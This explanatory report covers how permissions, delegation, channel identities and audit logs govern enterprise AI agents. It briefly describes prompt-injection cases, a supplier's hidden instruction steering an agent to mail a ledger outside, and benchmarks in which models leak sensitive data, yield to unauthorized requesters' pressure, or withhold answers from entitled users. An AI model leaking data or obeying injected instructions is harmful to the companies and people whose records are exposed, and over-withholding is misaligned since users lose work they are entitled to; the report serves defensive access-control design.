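| Dynamic Agent Risk | Rates an agent's risk as it works | Announced 19 October; preview from 17 November |
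| Dynamic Conditional Access | Restricts an agent as its risk rises | Announced 19 October |

Microsoft's *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026) gives the July date. Microsoft announced the risk preview at its Ignite conference (Microsoft, 2026).

Delegated permissions and Dynamic Permissions seem to enforce the user's limit differently. With a delegated token, the limit comes from the type of credential, because the service looks up Alice's access and has no other access to apply. Dynamic Permissions, as Bradley and Help Net Security describe it, enforces the limit through an organisation-wide policy. If an administrator can switch off that policy or exempt an agent from it, U drops out of the formula and the proof no longer applies.

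### OpenAI's workspace controls

OpenAI sells shared agents that a company's employees can build and run in ChatGPT or Slack. Its *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), current as of 29 April, describes controls at two levels. Administrators choose which apps and actions are available in the whole workspace, and in some apps they can allow reading but not writing. The person who builds an agent can restrict it further, but cannot give it apps that administrators haven't enabled or access beyond the connection's scopes. The administrators' controls correspond to O and the builder's to A. When the agent uses the employee's own connection to an app, U is the employee's permissions in that app.

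Administrators can also limit the arguments of an action across the workspace, and builders can do the same for a single agent. Priya's company could presumably let agents send email only to company addresses. If a supplier's hidden instruction then led the model to try to send the ledger to an outside address, the request would fail.

Neither level applies to a single run, so a builder who wants a narrow limit for the monthly reconciliation would have to make an agent for that job alone instead of using a general finance agent.

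Human approval is a weaker control than these limits. Actions that change data require a person's approval by default, but the builder can change this default. An administrator who must be certain that no agent will approve a payment would do better to disable the action for the whole workspace.

### A user who already has too much access

The intersection rule relies on Priya's permissions being right. Suppose she worked in payroll two years ago and nobody removed her access. U would then include "payroll.read", and the mistaken task in the table would let her agent read salaries. *How to secure Copilot AI agents*, a guide from the data security company Rubrik, warns that agents inherit this kind of stale access to shared files. Priya may have forgotten that she can open the payroll folder, but an agent that searches everything she can reach could find it in seconds.

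Removing payroll from the agent's ceiling would protect the records from this agent but leave Priya's own access in place. Removing it from U would also protect the records from every other agent she uses and from anyone who steals her password.

A company can also make U smaller most of the time. On 3 December 2026, Microsoft listed a preview that lets companies grant roles within an application only for the time someone needs them. If Priya activated her payment role only on Friday afternoons, an agent she started on a Wednesday couldn't use it. But if she activated the role on Friday while an agent was still working, U would include "payments.approve" for both her and the agent, so the agent's ceiling would still have to exclude that permission.

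### Two permitted actions that leak data together

The formula checks each action separately. Priya's agent may read suppliers' bank details and may send mail, so both actions are in E. If it reads the details and then mails them to an outsider, both actions pass the check. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) notes that agents chain actions across systems without a person approving each one.

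Entra's new preview partly addresses this with rules on separation of duties, the accounting principle that one person shouldn't control every step of a payment. An administrator can upload a file of up to 1,000 rules, each naming two roles that the same identity must not hold. In Bradley's example, an agent may create invoices or approve payments, but not both, and the company might use a separate agent for each job. This helps only if the second agent makes its own check instead of approving whatever the first one sends.

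Such a rule also can't prevent the leak from Priya's ledger, because her task needs both permissions. The company could limit the agent's recipients to her team, or remove its permission to send to outside addresses once it has read protected data, as Silverlock's Trust Ratchet would. With the second approach, T changes during the run, so whether the agent may send a message depends on what it has already read.

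### One label for different records

An intersection of labels can differ from an intersection of the actions they permit. Suppose Priya may read the ledger of the company's British subsidiary, while an administrator wrote the agent's ceiling for the German one. Both lists contain "ledger.read", so a broker that compares only the labels will issue a token with that scope. Written out in full, however, the sets have nothing in common:

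```
U = {(read, British ledger)}
A = {(read, German ledger)}
U ∩ A = {}
```

If the ledger looks up Priya's access, the agent can read the British entries, which Priya may read herself but the administrator didn't intend the agent to read. If the ledger treats the scope as permission to read everything, the agent can also read the German entries, and E is no longer within U.

Microsoft's mail permissions have the same problem. A delegated Mail.Read permission covers the mail that the user can read, while an application permission with the same name covers every mailbox in the organisation by default. A tool that compared only the names would treat the two permissions as equal.

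Names of individual records can mislead in the same way. In the workflow Vuppala describes for Biometric Update, an employee asks for access to a customer's dashboard. If two dashboards match, the agent asks her to choose. The workflow then uses the system's identifier for the dashboard, which stays the same even if someone renames the dashboard. It also uses a trusted link between her company sign-in and her account in the analytics application. Without that link, a broker could intersect the agent's permissions with those of another employee who has the same name.

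Even with exact identifiers, the proof is only as reliable as the rules that the ledger's developers write for comparing permissions.

### Connections that an agent's builder shares

Sometimes an agent uses the authority of someone who isn't in the conversation. Suppose Priya builds a reconciliation agent, connects it to the ledger with her own sign-in and shares it with the department. When Daniel runs it, the ledger receives a credential based on Priya's access. If B is what the builder may do, the formula becomes:

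```
E = B ∩ A ∩ O ∩ T
```

The agent still can't exceed Priya's permissions, but it can exceed Daniel's. If the task includes correcting errors, Daniel can change ledger entries by asking the agent, although he only has permission to read them. Every limit that administrators set still applies, but to Priya's permissions rather than Daniel's.

Microsoft's tools for building agents also allow this, under the name "maker credentials". In *Data Security & AI Report*, rodneymhungu (2026) warns that such agents can quietly give their users extra privileges on every run. Security teams that know to look for these agents can search for them in Microsoft Defender.

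A company could restore the user's limit by requiring both people's permissions:

```
E = U ∩ B ∩ A ∩ O ∩ T
```

The harness would have to identify Daniel and check what he may do in the ledger before using Priya's connection, because requests made through her connection don't otherwise identify him to the ledger. This is practical when he signs in to ChatGPT and runs the agent there, although OpenAI's agents can often use his own connection in that case. In Slack, they generally use a connection that belongs to the agent or its builder, because Slack can't pause a run while each person signs in to each app. OpenAI lets administrators decide who may publish agents with shared connections, so a company can limit this to people who know that they are sharing their own access.

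## Shared channels and scheduled tasks, where no single user fits

Priya's reconciliation has one person behind it from start to finish, but some work doesn't. A finance team might add an agent to its channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. Priya asks it for the March totals, Daniel asks it to explain one of them, and their manager tells it to repeat the comparison at 3 a.m. on the first of every month. The same agent serves all three people, and nobody is signed in when the monthly run starts.

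Anthropic announced Claude Tag, an agent for teams, as a beta on 23 June 2026 (*Introducing Claude Tag*). Anyone in a channel can give it work by typing @Claude. The whole channel shares one Claude, so a colleague can pick up a conversation where someone else stopped. Claude Tag doesn't use the permissions of whoever typed the request.

### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), published the day after the launch, explains why. The argument has four steps:

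1. Agents now keep working after the person who asked has logged off.
2. In a shared channel, several people steer the same agent.
3. So no one person's permissions are right for everything the agent does there.
4. So the agent should have its own accounts, with permissions that an administrator sets for each channel.

In support of the first step, Anthropic says that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Agents also schedule their own tasks and respond to events. This is hard to dispute, but logging off doesn't cancel a person's authority. People often authorize things in advance, as with a standing order at a bank, and OAuth lets a program keep working for a user who has gone offline. Curity, a company that sells access-control software, criticises much of Anthropic's design but accepts this step. Its *AI Agent Access Control*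 argues that a task shouldn't run on the credentials of a user who is no longer steering it. That is a good reason not to leave an agent running unattended with a powerful personal credential, but a narrow credential that the user approved in advance would meet the same concern.

For the second step, Anthropic describes three engineers and a product manager debugging together in a channel. Each message has a sender, and an agent could use that sender's access, which suits commands that stand alone. Slack's own integration with GitHub, a service where companies keep their code, works this way, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026). When someone types a command, the integration uses that person's GitHub token and can reach only what they can. But an agent in a channel also uses the earlier conversation, so its answer to Daniel may draw on material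 it fetched for Priya, which remains in the prompt even when the agent identifies Daniel as the sender.

The third step is sound, but it doesn't show that the requester's permissions should be ignored. A company could allow an action only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allow it. This is the intersection rule, with the channel's settings as the agent's permission ceiling. Anthropic plans to offer this, so it evidently doesn't think its argument rules it out. The drawback is that some steps might stop working when a colleague takes over a half-finished task. *How agent identity works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for the product, lists as an advantage that "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked."

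Separate accounts let an administrator end Claude's access everywhere by revoking one identity, instead of checking dozens of employees' accounts. Anthropic adds that a channel can't give people access to someone else's private documents, because it contains no personal credentials. Tenable, however, reports that Claude has its own app credential for GitHub, but that for other services connected through OAuth, such as Google Drive, the channel reuses the credential of the administrator who connected them. If that administrator used an everyday work account, the channel relies on a personal credential. A company can avoid this by creating a separate Drive account for Claude.

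Curity objects to separate accounts mainly because they hold standing privilege, meaning access that remains valid between tasks. Anthropic keeps the credentials away from the model, which makes them harder to steal, but anyone who can direct Claude in the channel can still use the access they provide.

### From a Slack message to a company system

Administrators group Claude's credentials, code repositories and instructions into "access bundles", which they can attach to one channel, a whole Slack workspace or the entire organisation. Channels inherit the workspace's settings unless an administrator overrides them. Each private channel has its own identity, while all public channels in a workspace share one. Claude's memory follows the same boundaries, so what it learns in a private legal channel doesn't appear elsewhere.

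Suppose Priya asks Claude, in the private finance channel, to chart last month's supplier payments from the company's data warehouse.

1. Anthropic starts a sandbox, an isolated computing environment on its own servers, for that thread. The sandbox contains none of the company's credentials.
2. Claude writes a query and sends it towards the warehouse. The request has to pass through Agent Proxy, which sits at the boundary between the sandbox and every other network.
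3. Agent Proxy compares the destination with the administrator's rules. The warehouse matches one of the channel's connections, so the proxy takes the credential from a separate store and adds it to the request. It forwards requests to some other approved sites without a credential and blocks the rest.
4. The warehouse runs the query under Claude's account, and Claude posts the chart in the thread.

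The proxy keeps the key away from the model, as the harness does in Silverlock's design. Its rules control which destinations Claude can reach, so the limits inside the warehouse have to come from the account. An administrator might give Claude a read-only warehouse account for a general channel and a read-write one for the data team's private channel. By default, an installation can also reach some software-package and developer sites, so a company worried about leaks should choose a stricter setting.

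A direct message doesn't belong to a channel, so Claude runs on Priya's own claude.ai account, uses her connections and puts her name on the result. There, she can ask Claude to search her mailbox, which it couldn't do in the finance channel.

### A repository that a member can't open

Anthropic acknowledges that a channel member can use Claude to read a code repository that they can't open themselves. If the channel's settings give Claude access to the repository, Claude can read it for any member who asks. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, describes a developer without access to a sensitive repository who asks Claude to summarise its code or prepare a change to it. The request succeeds because the permission belongs to Claude. The intersection rule no longer includes U, so there is no longer a proof that the agent can't exceed its user's permissions.

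Anthropic calls this "unusual" but necessary for agents that work on their own and in teams. When using Claude Tag internally, it also found that each connected system made the others more useful, because Claude could combine a Slack thread, a document, a support ticket and a warehouse query in one answer. Anthropic reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant generous access from the start, but it recommends beginning with a few channels, reading the audit trail and adding one grant at a time.

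Administrators can limit what Claude can do in a channel to what the channel's least-privileged member may do. Nobody then gains extra access through Claude, but an administrator has to keep the settings up to date, for example by narrowing Claude's access by the time a contractor joins the finance channel.

Other safeguards limit who can ask. Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates* explains that Claude is off by default in channels with guests, and always off in channels shared with another company. In other channels, anyone in the connected Slack workspace can use it by default, even without a Claude account. Enterprise customers can restrict it to people with certain roles. Claude then ignores requests from everyone else and doesn't receive the text of their replies in a thread. This restriction covers the whole workspace, so an administrator can't list the people who may use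 Claude in one channel.

Public channels need the most care. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that the rule for joining such a channel becomes the access control for everything Claude can reach there. In most workspaces anyone can join, so an employee who joins to follow a project's news could gain the use of its repositories without anyone deciding to grant that access.

None of these safeguards checks the requester against the repository's own access list. In June, Anthropic announced two additions that would help. An "identity-aware overlay" would let Claude act only when both the channel's settings and the requester's permissions allow it. One-off approvals would let a user permit a single sensitive action without permanently expanding Claude's access.

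Neither seems to have shipped by the end of November. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record Claude Tag's launch but list neither addition up to and including the entry of 30 November. An entry on 5 November mentions "additional access controls" for enterprise customers without naming them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) record a new way, available from 23 October, for companies' own software to change channel settings and attach access bundles. That could make it easier to narrow Claude's access when a contractor joins, but it doesn't check who is asking. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, also describes the overlay as announced but not yet shipped, and advises companies to treat channel membership as a grant of access until the overlay ships.

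### The case for keeping a person in the chain

Curity agrees that an agent needs its own identity, but wants each request to include the person's identity too. When Claude calls a company's system from a channel, the system receives only Claude's identity, so it can't block requests from Daniel in particular. Curity would put both identities in one token, as in delegation. Each token would be issued for a single interaction, and every call would be checked. Curity also points out that Anthropic built the agent and the access controls together. A company whose systems accept agents from many suppliers can't trust all of them in the same way.

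Zenity objects that the company's systems record only Claude, while the link to the requester is in Anthropic's log. It proposes checking each action before it happens, including whether someone has manipulated the prompt. Such a check could stop a suspicious export, but it wouldn't stop Daniel from reading an ordinary file in a repository he isn't allowed to access unless it also looked up his permissions.

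Both companies sell the kind of control they recommend, but their description of the gap may still be right. Silverlock, writing for Cloudflare, makes a more modest case. His design requires one authority, fixed before a task starts, and he doesn't think anyone can yet build reliable access control for an agent that serves several people at once. Putting the requester's name in every token would let the ledger identify who requested the data, but it wouldn't control what the agent does with it afterwards.

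### Alice and Bob under four policies

In Silverlock's example, one agent serves Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a thread using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. The outcome depends on the company's policy.

| Policy | Alice asks about revenue | Bob asks about revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Requester's permissions | The agent reads the data | The agent can't fetch the data, but may repeat what it told Alice |
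| Common permissions only | The agent can't read the data | The agent can't read the data |
| Channel permissions | Depends on the channel's settings | The same as for Alice |
| Labels on every retrieved item | The agent reads the data, and software marks it as restricted | Software leaves the marked data out of the prompt |

Using the requester's permissions protects the revenue system but not the conversation. The figures may still be in the agent's prompt or a saved answer, and Silverlock considers reusing Alice's answer for Bob an authorization bug. In a Slack channel, Bob may not have to ask, because he can read the reply the agent posted to Alice.

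Common permissions prevent this by limiting the agent to what both people may see, U(Alice) ∩ U(Bob). Each added person can reduce what the agent may use. If eleven people who may see revenue data add a twelfth who may not, the agent can no longer help any of them with it.

Under channel permissions, which Claude Tag uses, the administrator chooses what data the channel can access. Bob can see revenue data if the channel has it, but Alice has to ask elsewhere if the administrator withholds it. Setting the limit by the least-privileged member, as Anthropic suggests, gives a result close to common permissions, except that a person has to maintain the limit.

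For future work, Silverlock suggests that every document, tool result and saved answer carry a label recording the authority under which the agent obtained it. Software would compare these labels with the permissions of whoever is asking, once before the data enters the prompt and again before the agent sends its answer. Bob would then get an answer based on everything except the revenue data.

The difficulty starts when the model combines sources. If it summarises one revenue report and nine public documents, any sentence might contain a revenue figure. To be safe, the software would have to restrict the whole summary to Alice, and over a long thread more and more of the conversation would be visible only to her. Asking the model which sentences are safe would make it responsible for enforcement again. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that tracks permissions through the whole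 process.

Labels are also less useful in a channel than in a private reply, because everyone in the channel can read a post. The software would have to check every member's permissions, not only the asker's, and the agent could post only what all members may see. Anthropic's planned overlay is similarly limited because, as described, it would check Alice's permissions when she asks but not Bob's when he reads the answer. The safest arrangement available now is probably to limit a channel to information all its members may see and use direct messages for everything else.

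### Leaving the decision to the model

Two benchmarks suggest that a company shouldn't rely on the model to work out for itself what to tell Bob.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. In each task, an agent searched one user's mail, chats and other records, then wrote to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague, someone in another part of the organisation or an outsider. By default, the records contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient shouldn't receive, such as the user's walk-away price in a negotiation. GPT-5.2 simulated the tools and judged the messages, and its judgments matched those of human judges 83% to 91% of the time.

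| Model | Tasks with at least one sensitive item disclosed | Sensitive items disclosed | Needed items delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the least of the nine models, seemingly in part because it delivered little information of any kind. Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information reduced the share of tasks with a disclosure from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it then delivered only 81.0% of what the recipient needed. When the user listed sources to consult without removing the sensitive ones, GPT-5's disclosure rate nearly doubled.

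Each of these agents served one user, who was entitled to see everything, so the benchmark doesn't test a shared agent. It does show that a model with correct access permissions can still pass information to the wrong reader. The tested models are old, and newer ones may do better.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested shared agents directly in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, using 26 models, including more recent ones. In one scenario, the model controls access to a resource such as a salary database and is told who may use it. Simulated colleagues then ask for information over up to ten rounds. In some versions, an unauthorized person claims to have permission, applies pressure or plays a role. The privacy score measures how well the model withholds data from people without access, and the utility score measures how well it serves people with access.

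| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost every secret, but it often failed people who were entitled to an answer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score started at 99.7 and fell to 91.1 by the tenth round. A company that tested it only with single questions would have missed this drop, and a Slack thread can easily run past ten messages.

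The researchers also reran conversations with four models after removing the other speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's final privacy score rose from 78.3 to 89.6, but GPT-5.2's fell from 100 to 68.1. Having other people present therefore doesn't always cause leaks, and sometimes seems to prevent them. All four models served authorized users better when they were alone, and GPT-5.2's utility score rose from 60.3 to 99.5.

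A scheduling test supports Anthropic's second step more clearly. The best model, GLM-5.3, arranged a valid meeting only 80.1% of the time. Four other models succeeded 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for all the participants than when they had to deal with several people, with the same calendars and constraints. Keeping track of several people is hard for these models even when nobody is trying to deceive them.

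Seniority can also mislead a model. In another test, the prompt gave the most junior person the highest authority and explained that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy was 6.7 points lower than when titles and authority matched, while three other models' accuracy barely changed. If a vice-president contradicted Priya about a ledger she is responsible for, some models might side with the vice-president.

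Neither benchmark measures Claude Tag, which has controls outside the model. A model in the finance channel can't reveal a legal document that Agent Proxy never let it fetch. But once the channel's settings allow the document, the proxy can't determine which colleagues should be told about it.

### OpenAI's agents in Slack

OpenAI's workspace agents can often use Daniel's own connection in ChatGPT. They generally use a shared connection in Slack, because Slack can't pause for each person to sign in. The same request could therefore fail in ChatGPT and succeed in Slack.

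The sign-in problem can be worked around. Slack's GitHub integration uses a separate token for each person, and people could connect their accounts before they need them. But every member would have to connect every app the agent uses, and one missing connection could stop a shared task halfway.

The agents' memory is also separated, by user in ChatGPT and by channel in Slack, and nothing carries over between the two. What an agent remembers from Priya's private work in ChatGPT therefore won't turn up in the finance channel. But everyone in the channel shares one memory, so the agent can answer Bob using something it learned from Alice.

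In Slack, a person must approve an agent's changes to data by default, but this helps only if that person has the authority to make the change. If Daniel could approve a correction made through Priya's connection, he would be changing a ledger he is only allowed to read. A company that wants individual permissions to apply could keep its ledger agents in ChatGPT and limit Slack to agents whose data everyone in the channel may see.

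### Whose authority applies at 3 a.m.

Suppose Priya schedules the reconciliation for 3 a.m. on the first of each month. Unlike a request in a busy channel, this task has an obvious author, but she is asleep when it runs.

The run could use Priya's authority. WorkOS's session-based design wouldn't allow this if she had logged out, so the company would need a credential that outlasts her session. It might store a refresh token for a month, even though the run would need it for only two minutes. Anyone who stole the token during the rest of the month could use it to act with her authority.

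Claude Tag uses the channel's authority instead. Any channel member can create, list or disable scheduled jobs, which run on the channel's credentials. The 3 a.m. run therefore has the same access as a daytime request in that channel. Priya's permissions don't matter when she creates the job or when it runs. If the channel can read the ledger, Daniel could schedule the same job even if he couldn't read the ledger himself.

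Silverlock's nightly reconciliation runs under a lasting approval, the task template, but gets a new credential for each run that expires after ten minutes, so a thief couldn't use one from last month. The principal whose authority limits the template can be a person or a system that acts on a person's standing authority. The agent service exchanges its own, broader identity for the task credential, so the company still has to protect that identity. Even so, this looks like the best of the three approaches, because only a written approval lasts from month to month, and people can review it.

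Nobody is awake to answer questions during the run. If the agent finds an error at 3:02 and needs permission to correct it, it has to wait until morning or stop. A company could avoid the delay by approving corrections in advance, but then an instruction hidden in a supplier's statement could get the agent to make changes that would otherwise need someone's permission.

An event can also start a run, such as when an agent checks every invoice that arrives by email. The supplier's message triggers the work, but the supplier has no authority inside the company and mustn't be treated as the initiating user. The authority should come from whoever approved the trigger, and the agent should treat the message only as data. Under Silverlock's design, each event starts a new task with its own limits, so permissions granted for one invoice don't carry over to the next.

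People in a channel can also start work without intending to, because Claude may respond to a message that doesn't mention it if it judges that a reply is warranted. Zenity argues that an agent that monitors conversations and follows up on stalled work gives malicious instructions more chances to influence it. Channel permissions at least set a known limit on such a run, whereas using the requester's permissions would require the company to decide whether a passing remark from Priya was enough to give the agent her access.

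### When the schedule's author leaves

If Priya leaves the company in June, whether the July run works depends on whose credential it uses. A job that uses hers should fail once administrators disable her account. This protects the ledger, but her colleagues may not notice the failure until someone looks for the July summary. If the administrators disable her sign-in but miss a refresh token that still works, the job will keep running under her name.

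A Slack agent that relies on a connection Priya built has the same weakness, and it affects more people. Closing her account could stop the agent for the whole channel.

In Claude Tag, Priya's departure doesn't change the channel's credentials, so her scheduled job would presumably continue. Any remaining member can disable it, but nobody is required to. If someone removes Claude from the channel, its scheduled jobs stay on record, and adding Claude back restores them. Deleting an access bundle removes the credentials but leaves the jobs, so someone would have to disable Priya's job separately.

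An administrator's departure could do more damage. If a Google Drive connection relies on the administrator's credential, and closing their account invalidates that credential, every channel that shares the connection will lose access to Drive at once, including channels whose members are all still there.

Under Silverlock's rule, whether the July run can start depends on the principal named for it. If the principal is Priya, she no longer has any permissions to combine with the template, so the run can't start. If it is a finance department service, the run goes ahead, and the company needs another way to find out whether anyone still wants it. The company could record a current owner for each schedule and make every approval expire after 90 days. If Priya had renewed her approval just before leaving, the monthly job would run about three more times and then stop until a colleague took it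 over.

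## What the audit log records when an agent acts

Suppose that in April an administrator lets the reconciliation agent correct the errors it finds. On 1 May the agent notices that someone swapped two digits in a supplier's balance, and it changes the row from $1,840 to $1,480. Months later an auditor comes across the change. The auditor may want to know everything this agent did, or everything that was done for Priya. The ledger's entry for the change depends on how the agent signed in:

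```
Impersonation
{ "time": "2026-05-01T09:12:04Z",
  "actor": "priya",
  "action": "update", "row": "april/1187",
  "before": 1840, "after": 1480 }

Delegation
{ "time": "2026-05-01T09:12:04Z",
  "actor": "reconciliation-agent-4821",
  "on_behalf_of": "priya",
  "action": "update", "row": "april/1187",
  "before": 1840, "after": 1480 }

Agent's own account
{ "time": "2026-05-01T09:12:04Z",
  "actor": "finance-agent",
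  "action": "update", "row": "april/1187",
  "before": 1840, "after": 1480 }
```

| Entry | What did this agent do? | What was done for Priya? |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | No answer | The change is listed, mixed in with her own edits |
| Delegation | The change is listed | The change is listed |
| Agent's own account | The change is listed, along with work for everyone else | No answer |

The harness's log can fill the gaps in the first and last rows if it recorded the call and who asked for it. The auditor then has to match that record to the ledger's entry, usually by time. This works if only one agent was running, but if Priya had three agents open and was editing the ledger herself at 09:12, the auditor can only guess at the match.

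An auditor can answer both questions from the delegation entry only if the ledger's developers store both names and the auditor searches the right field for each.

### The same two identities under different field names

Companies that have built agents into their products have chosen different fields for the person and the agent.

| Log | Field for the person | Field for the agent | Listed as acting |
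|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | user | actor | The agent |
| GitLab, default | human_author_id | author_id | The agent's service account |
| GitLab, person's own token | author_id | No author field | The person |
| Datadog | delegator | usr | The agent |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | UserId | AgentId, AgentName | The person |

On GitHub, an administrator can filter the audit log for actions by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. According to GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, each entry marks the actor as an agent and names the person who initiated the event in the "user" field. If the event came from an agent session, the entry also has an "agent_session_id", so an investigator can separate two sessions that the same person started. The filtered view goes back 180 days, so a company with a yearly audit has to export entries before they drop out of it.

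GitLab, a competing code service, runs agent sessions under what it calls a composite identity. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the audit event lists the service account as the author and names the person who started the session in its details. If the session uses that person's own token, the event lists the person as the author and omits the extra fields. The session record still gives the type of agent, but a search by author would return the agent's work under the person's name. The feature is in beta, and GitLab doesn't store these events unless someone turns storage on. A company that runs its own gateway between GitLab and the models must also configure it to forward the events, or the dashboard stays empty.

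Datadog sells software for monitoring computer systems, and its agents can act inside a customer's account. When one of them acts for a person, the agent fills the "usr" fields and the person moves to "delegator". Datadog's *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization* therefore gives two searches:

```
What Priya did herself:
@usr.id:PRIYA

What she did, and what Datadog's agents did for her:
(@usr.id:PRIYA OR @delegator.id:PRIYA)
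```

In GitHub's log, "user" means the person, but "usr" in Datadog's log can mean the agent. A security team might copy both logs into a SIEM, a system that collects logs from many sources and searches them together. If the team maps both fields to one column, that column will mix people and agents. WorkOS's reversed "sub" and "act" claims cause the same problem in tokens.

Datadog is unusually open about the gaps in its audit log. Entries for actions taken from its full chat page name the person, but entries for actions from the small chat panel don't yet. Its tool for building custom agents doesn't fill in the agent fields. If a customer connects an outside agent with an ordinary key, the agent's actions look the same in the log as any other use of that key, unless the agent goes through Datadog's MCP server. An entry without the agent fields may therefore still record an agent's action.

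In Microsoft 365, the audit record of a Copilot conversation lists the person in the user field, and includes an identifier and a readable name for the agent if a particular one took part. If Copilot opens a file for Priya, the log records a Copilot interaction instead of the usual file-open event. An investigator who searches only for file-open events will miss this access.

Entra's audit log has fields for who initiated and who performed an operation, and either can contain an agent. Microsoft therefore added an "agentType" property, which shows whether the identity is an ordinary one, an agent, an agent's user account or the blueprint from which a company creates agents. A "blueprintId" links all the agents made from one blueprint, which helps if the fault is in their shared design. Programs that read the log through Microsoft's interface must send a special header to receive the "agentType"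 value for an agent's user account.

Agent sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, because some agents sign in with a user's permissions and others with their own. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' existing alerts don't recognise the new agent types. A sign-in log shows only that Priya's agent got access at 09:10, while the ledger's log records the row it changed.

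### What OpenAI's logs contain

The company's own systems log what reaches them. The AI provider sees different information, which can include the request, the model's replies and the tool calls.

OpenAI logs the start, completion or failure of each workspace agent run, the agent's messages, and its use of skills and memory. Each call to a connected app produces one event when the agent requests it and another when it completes, so an investigator can look for calls that never finished. Changes to triggers have their own events, which would help identify who scheduled a job. A separate interface provides each agent's full configuration and a log of every change to it. With these, an auditor in June could check what instructions and apps the agent had on 1 May.

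Customers on the Enterprise and Edu plans can download the events as files that each cover about ten minutes. OpenAI aims to have 99% of events in a file within 30 minutes. This is fast enough for an investigation but slow for an alarm, because an agent making ten calls a second could make 18,000 calls in that time.

OpenAI delivers each event "at least once", so the same event can arrive twice. An auditor counting payments needs to remove these duplicates, which share an event identifier. Two records with different identifiers may mean that the agent really did pay twice.

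OpenAI announced logs for its coding agent, Codex, in the same system somewhat earlier. Its 11 December 2025 update to *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) announced the current log platform, with new logs for administrators' actions, sign-ins and the use of Codex.

### What Anthropic's exports cover

Anthropic's Compliance API lets customers' software fetch two main kinds of records. The Activity Feed lists administrative events and actions on resources such as chats and files, while session transcripts contain the conversations and tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration*, entries in the feed appear within a minute and remain for six years, but recording starts only when a company turns the API on.

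Transcripts for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, are fairly new. Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, an unofficial guide from February 2026, listed Cowork sessions as missing from Anthropic's audit logs. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* later announced transcripts for both products, in beta, and described this as closing a gap. Coverage now depends on where the agent runs and how the user signed in.

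| Where the agent runs | Transcript | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Cowork on the user's computer | Yes | Six years by default |
| Cowork in the cloud | Yes | No default period |
| Claude Code on the user's computer, company sign-in | Yes | Six years by default |
| Claude Code with an API key, or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | No | |
| Claude Code in the cloud | No | |
| Claude Tag in Slack | Yes | No default period |

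A developer running the same program on the same laptop leaves a transcript when signed in with the company account, but not when using an API key. Companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's API also get no prompts or replies from the Compliance API.

Even a full transcript omits the model's reasoning, images and tool definitions, according to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*. For sessions on a user's computer, a marker also replaces the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell from the transcript whether Priya's agent had a payment tool that it never used. By default, the interface also cuts each tool input and each piece of text in a result to 10,000 bytes. If the ledger returned 50,000 bytes of entries as one piece, the investigator would get the first fifth and have to request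 the rest.

Anthropic doesn't mask passwords or keys in the transcripts of local sessions. If a credential gets into the prompt, it can stay in the record for six years, and anyone allowed to read transcripts can find it.

Claude Tag is the hardest of these products to search by person. Anthropic acknowledges that administrators have no single log of every task and who asked for it. A session that starts with a mention in a channel belongs to the agent, so a search for sessions by user leaves it out. To find what Claude did for Priya, an investigator has to list all the sessions and check a separate field, which can be empty, for the person who started each one. If several people steered a thread, the investigator must also check who sent each message, which is possible only where Anthropic could identify the sender.

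The company's own systems usually record Claude's actions under its service account. Claude Tag can now also use a member's personal connections in a channel; Anthropic previously limited this to direct messages. The connected system records those actions under the member's name, so two requests in one thread could be logged under Claude's account in one system and the member's name in another.

### Following one task from system to system

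Priya's reconciliation leaves traces in at least four places: the broker that issued her agent's tokens, the harness, the ledger and the mail system. If they all store the same identifier for the run, one search can bring the traces together. Suppose the run is "7f3c":

```
09:10:02  broker   issued task token         run 7f3c
09:12:03  harness  allowed ledger update     run 7f3c
09:12:04  ledger   updated april/1187        run 7f3c
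09:14:30  mail     sent one message          run (none)
```

The mail system has no field for recording the run, so an investigator would have to use the time, sender and recipients to connect the message to the rest of the task.

Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* recommends carrying one such identifier through every step, including requests for approval. Auth0 sells a way to get approval while the agent works in the background. The harness asks the authorization server for permission, the server sends a prompt to Priya's phone, and the harness receives a token only if she agrees. The log records the request and whether she approved it, refused it or let it expire. If the request carries the run's identifier, an investigator can connect her approval to the payment that followed. Otherwise the log shows only an approval at 09:13 and a payment at 09:14, and the approval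 may have been for another agent that was waiting at the same moment.

The identifier is more reliable if the broker puts it in the signed token, because the harness can't change it there and the ledger only has to copy it into the log. If the harness instead adds it to each request as an ordinary label, a faulty or compromised harness could attach the wrong one.

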